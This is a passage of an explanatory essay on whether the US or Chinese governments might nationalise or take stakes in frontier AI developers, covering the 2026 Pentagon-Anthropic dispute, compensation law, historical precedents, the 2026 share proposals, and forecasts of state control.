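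The next premise, that companies cannot protect the technology, has some evidence behind it. In July 2024 *The New York Times* reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before, and that the company had not told the FBI. But government ownership is an uncertain remedy. Soviet agents obtained detailed descriptions of the plutonium bomb from the Manhattan Project, which the Army guarded. The government can also set security rules for private firms, as it does for defence contractors that handle classified work.

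The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 was the clearest test of the premise that a government will refuse to depend on private owners. The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's conditions, but it turned to OpenAI instead of taking Anthropic over. When a customer has several suppliers, replacing a difficult one is much easier than running it. The government depends more heavily on SpaceX for launches than it did on Anthropic, and officials have responded by paying for competitors.

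The case for a takeover would therefore be much stronger if one company pulled far ahead of the others and refused to cooperate. It would also be stronger if officials came to believe that AI might soon escape human control. In listing the legal and financial obstacles, Cheng and Katzke assume that politicians will keep weighing AI against other priorities, as they do with most industries. A government that feared a catastrophe would probably find a way around many of those obstacles, just as the cost of an atomic bomb did not hold Roosevelt back for long in 1942.

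### What happens to the people

A government can take over buildings and computers, but it cannot make researchers work well. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard, who spent several years on the technical side of a leading developer, considers what might happen if the government tried to coerce such a lab.

The government first obtains an existing model on its own terms, and within about three months competitors have something better. The government then asks for the newest model, which refuses some military requests because of how the company trained it. After a legal fight, the company has to retrain the model. Staff who dislike the work stop staying late, and the retraining takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month. Investors see that the government can interfere with the company's main asset and value the company lower,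 which makes it harder for the company to pay for the computers it has already ordered. The government rescues the company with loan guarantees and takes board seats in return, but by then the best models come from elsewhere.

This scenario is a thought experiment, and the 2026 dispute is only a partial test of it. Anthropic announced Mythos within weeks of the Pentagon labelling the company a supply-chain risk, and its models were still among the strongest at the end of the year. So a public fight with the government does not by itself ruin a developer. But in the scenario, employees start to leave when the company gives in. Anthropic refused, which gave its employees reason to be proud of it, and the Pentagon never forced it to retrain anything.

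jhallard thinks that knowledge which exists only in researchers' heads and habits is the hardest part to seize. Meta provides some support. It hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind for enormous sums in 2025 and still trailed the leading developers in late 2026. If a rich company cannot buy its way to the front with willing recruits, a government with unwilling ones should find it harder.

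This protection may not last. Every leading developer is trying to automate its own research, and AI already writes most of the leading companies' code. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable people collapses under pressure. If it had 15 executives and largely automated laboratories, it would resemble a defence contractor, the kind of company Washington has long experience of managing. The government could wait for that change. That possibility weakens the objection about talent more than any legal argument does, although nobody knows whether the most skilled researchers can be replaced.

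### Paying the owners

The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes. Senator Bernie Sanders estimates that half the shares of the largest AI companies are worth almost $7 trillion, so all the shares would be worth about $14 trillion, or roughly two years of federal spending. He made the estimate for his own proposal, and the figure would shrink if share prices fell, but the government's position is still different from 1942. The Army owned the atomic industry because it built most of it, for under $2 billion.

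In 1982, President François Mitterrand's government in France moved to nationalise five large industrial groups and most of the remaining private banks. The Constitutional Council accepted the principle but ruled that the terms underpaid shareholders, so parliament had to pass a second law with higher compensation. Later governments sold most of the companies, starting in 1986.

When the US government has taken control of large companies in peacetime, it has usually been rescuing them. It created the freight railway Conrail out of bankrupt lines in 1976, took over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, and acquired about 61% of General Motors during the carmaker's bankruptcy in 2009, selling its last shares in 2013. Cheng and Katzke cite all three cases. In each, the owners had little left to lose, and the managers needed the money too badly to resist.

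The main exceptions came in wartime. In December 1917 President Wilson took over the country's railways, which were still running but badly congested. The government guaranteed the owners their average pre-war earnings and returned the lines in 1920.

These precedents suggest that an AI developer is most likely to come under public ownership after a financial collapse or during a major war. The developers have promised to buy far more computing power than they can pay for without continued growth. If investors lost confidence, a government that considered a developer vital would have to choose between bailing it out and letting it fail, and it could ask for control in return for a bailout.

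### One project or several

Public ownership would probably also mean fewer projects, because the main attraction of a "Manhattan Project" is to pool researchers and computers. In late 2024 Rose Hadshar, Tom Davidson and a colleague at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compared a single Western project with several competing ones. A single project would end the race among Western companies, which might leave more time for safety work, but it could also alarm China and intensify the international race. It could afford better security, but it would also be the obvious target for foreign spies. They found it hard to say which effect was larger, for either racing or security.

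They were more confident about the risk of concentrated power. A single project would have no competitor that could offer an alternative or expose its mistakes, and whoever controlled it could gain enormous power over everyone else. They tentatively concluded that merging the projects would be a mistake.

Aschenbrenner had considered this danger and thought private control was worse. He argued that American institutions have kept nuclear weapons under civilian control for eight decades, whereas no comparable checks apply to the head of a company. His comparison is less reassuring if AI can do the work of officials and soldiers. A president who wants to abuse power today needs many people to carry out the orders, and some will refuse. Nuclear weapons removed that check only for the decision to launch.

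*The Manhattan Trap*, which Katzke later wrote with Gideon Futerman, argues that a race to superintelligent AI would be self-defeating. If Washington and Beijing both believe that the first country to build it will dominate the other, the country that is behind has a strong reason to sabotage or attack its rival before the rival succeeds. Both also have reason to neglect safety, and the winner's government would hold so much power that its own democracy might not survive. All these dangers follow from the same belief that makes the race attractive. Katzke and Futerman think both countries would prefer mutual restraint if each could check what the other was doing.

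*The Manhattan Trap* makes a good argument against a crash programme, but the argument applies as much to companies that race as to governments. It does not count against a government that takes over the developers to slow them down, which would find restraint easier to enforce with one project than with five. Supporters of a takeover could accept everything in the paper if they mainly fear an accident, but not if they want to beat China.

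### Washington as a shareholder

The US government became a large shareholder in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. On 7 August President Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in China. Tan then visited the White House, and on 22 August Intel announced that the government would take a stake of about 10%. The government paid with about $8.9 billion it had already awarded Intel for chip-making but had not yet handed over. It agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

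Sandler's *State Capitalism in America* describes several similar deals in 2025. The Pentagon used the Defense Production Act to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which mines rare-earth metals. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel, the US government received a "golden share", a single share that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as closing plants or moving the headquarters. This gives the government more control than its 10% stake in Intel.

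According to Sandler, most of these investments have no sound basis in the laws that govern federal spending, and MP Materials warned its investors that somebody might challenge its deal. He also worries that a government that owns shares in one chipmaker has a reason to favour it over a newcomer, and that officials who can raise a company's share price overnight can enrich their friends.

The financial success of the government's stake in Intel made such stakes popular inside the administration. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reported in June 2026 that Intel's share price had risen about fourfold since the purchase. Trump said after the deal, "I hope I'm going to have many more cases like it". In May 2026 the government also agreed to take stakes in nine quantum-computing companies.

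### The 2026 proposals for public ownership

OpenAI itself proposed that the government own part of the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea with Trump in early 2025, and the company published a plan for a public wealth fund in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had been privately pitching a stake to officials well before Sanders announced his own plan in June. In July the *Financial Times* reported that the proposal would have leading AI companies each give up 5% of their shares, and Moon (2026) repeated the figure in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.

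Officials discussed voluntary gifts of shares, with the income going to American households. The plan had little to do with government control. According to Semafor, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted a type of sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred a different structure. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the plan. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was not discussing a stake with the government.

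Bernie Sanders wanted public control of AI companies as well as money from them. His Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June. Companies with more than $200 million a year in AI sales would pay a one-time tax of half their shares. Those with other businesses would first have to separate out the AI business, and the public would own half of it. Quartz (2026) describes a seven-member commission, chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate, that would vote the shares and could oppose decisions that harmed Americans.

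Supporters say that the fund could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. Paying $1,000 to each of about 340 million people would take $340 billion, or roughly 5% of the fund, which is plausible if the companies keep their value. The commission would have less control than it sounds. With exactly half of the votes, it could block any measure that needs a shareholder majority, but it could not pass one alone. Shareholders also do not normally vote on whether to release a model, so the commissioners would have to use their votes to choose directors who agreed with them.

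The word "tax" matters legally because the government must pay for property it takes but not for what it taxes. A court might well decide that a tax payable only in a company's own shares is a taking of property. Critics interviewed by The Center Square raised practical objections, mainly that American companies would fall behind and move work abroad. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist and seldom an ally of Sanders, also demanded that the public receive half.

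Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, went further. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), he compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction that a few rich men should not own. Many readers thought he was proposing a bailout, so he wrote a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), saying the owners should receive nothing. He calls this a question of sovereignty and suggests using the Defense Production Act. But the Act no longer lets a president seize a company, and the old power to do so required payment, so his plan would need a new law and probably a change to the Constitution.

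In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes every form of government ownership of AI companies. He argues that markets discover what works by letting many firms try, while officials who owned AI companies would have to decide which firms and technical approaches to support. He thinks ordinary taxes and general rules could share the wealth and reduce the risks without officials making those choices. He is right that a tax would raise money more simply. He is less persuasive when he treats a 5% stake that pays dividends as the same danger as full ownership, since a 5% shareholder decides very little.

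Even a small stake could affect regulation, however. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that the government would have a financial interest in its own decisions about whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress abolished it in 1974, largely because critics thought its promotion of the industry had compromised its regulation. The public could therefore have less control over AI if the government owned shares in AI firms than if it only regulated them.

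By early December none of these plans had been carried out. Trump told *TIME* that the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, saying "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 1 October). Congress had not passed the Sanders bill. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligent AI, wording that also appears in a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Both bills would only have officials study these options.

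### How the forecasts stand

Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed. As of late 2026, the US government was not running the kind of project he described, and no developer had moved its main researchers to a government site. The closest programme in name is the Genesis Mission, which the Trump administration compared to the Manhattan Project when launching it in November 2025, but the programme does not own or direct the leading developers.

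Money is the clearest difference. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of American economic output. The same share today would be roughly $125 billion a year, against the $5 billion or so that agencies have committed to Genesis. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend about six times the $125 billion on capital projects in 2026. A government that matched the Manhattan Project's share of output would therefore still be a minor investor in AI, and would have to work through the companies or take what they had built.

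Cheng and Katzke's forecast fits events better. On a generous count, the federal government had used six of their 13 levers on frontier developers by December 2026. It had tested models before release, signed military contracts, restricted customers, limited chip exports, briefly barred foreign employees from two models and consulted on what companies should disclose about weaknesses in cryptography. Most of these measures were mild, voluntary or short-lived. It had not chosen any developer's executives, capped any developer's training runs or bought shares in one.

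Government control rose overall, but the steps have not built on one another as the theory implies. Officials dropped the duty to report safety tests and the planned licences for model weights, and loosened the chip limits. A forecast of soft nationalisation should include such retreats, but Cheng and Katzke's did not.

The Cairo Review forecasts more definite stages. Officials first learn what companies are building, then require permission for some releases, and finally bring the companies into classified work with government priority for computing power. Outright takeover comes after that, if at all. Events have not followed this order, since Anthropic and other developers were doing classified work before the government tried to control any release.

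The same article names four events that could push Washington further: a model with dangerous abilities, an advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on AI, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough. Mythos was arguably such a model, and the Pentagon's demand for Claude without conditions suggests that military dependence had begun. Washington responded with letters, a voluntary testing scheme and a blacklisting. This counts against the view that a sufficiently powerful model will lead straight to a takeover, although much stronger models may come.

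### How China steers its companies

A takeover should be easier in China, where courts and shareholders can resist much less, but the government relies on what The Cairo Review calls "state steering". It has told the large state-owned companies to invest in computing centres and support open-source projects, and its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 includes state purchases of computing services, model testing and national monitoring. A private developer can therefore rent its computers from the state, sell to the state and pass the state's tests while remaining privately owned.

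When a state buys shares, even a small holding can give it a lot of influence. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. The US government owns about 10% of Intel and has no board seat. Zhipu, one of the best-known Chinese model developers, took money in 2025 from investment companies owned by several cities. City investors want jobs and tax revenue as well as national strength, so their investment does not necessarily give Beijing control.

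Chinese AI laboratories may have looser ties to the military than American ones do. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that they are deeply involved with the armed forces, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA. But Chinese military contracts are harder for outsiders to see, so this absence of evidence is only weak evidence of looser ties. Reuters reported in October 2025 that military purchasing notices mentioned DeepSeek's models, but the army can run these without asking the company because DeepSeek publishes its model weights. Open publication therefore removes one reason for the state to take over a laboratory.

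Beijing might take tougher measures if a company became indispensable and resisted guidance, if a model caused a major accident or political unrest, or if war broke out over Taiwan. It might also act if American companies crossed a dangerous threshold first, or if Chinese developers moved too much of their computing abroad. Even then, the article forecasts stricter licences, Communist Party supervision and direct instructions before any formal seizure. This is one analyst's judgement, and Beijing has not published any such plan.

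The United States and China may also each increase state control because they believe the other already has. According to the same article, Chinese analysts already see the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let private values limit military use, while many Americans assume that Chinese companies are effectively state-run. So far Beijing's most visible move has been the October draft of export controls, which would leave the ownership of its AI companies unchanged.
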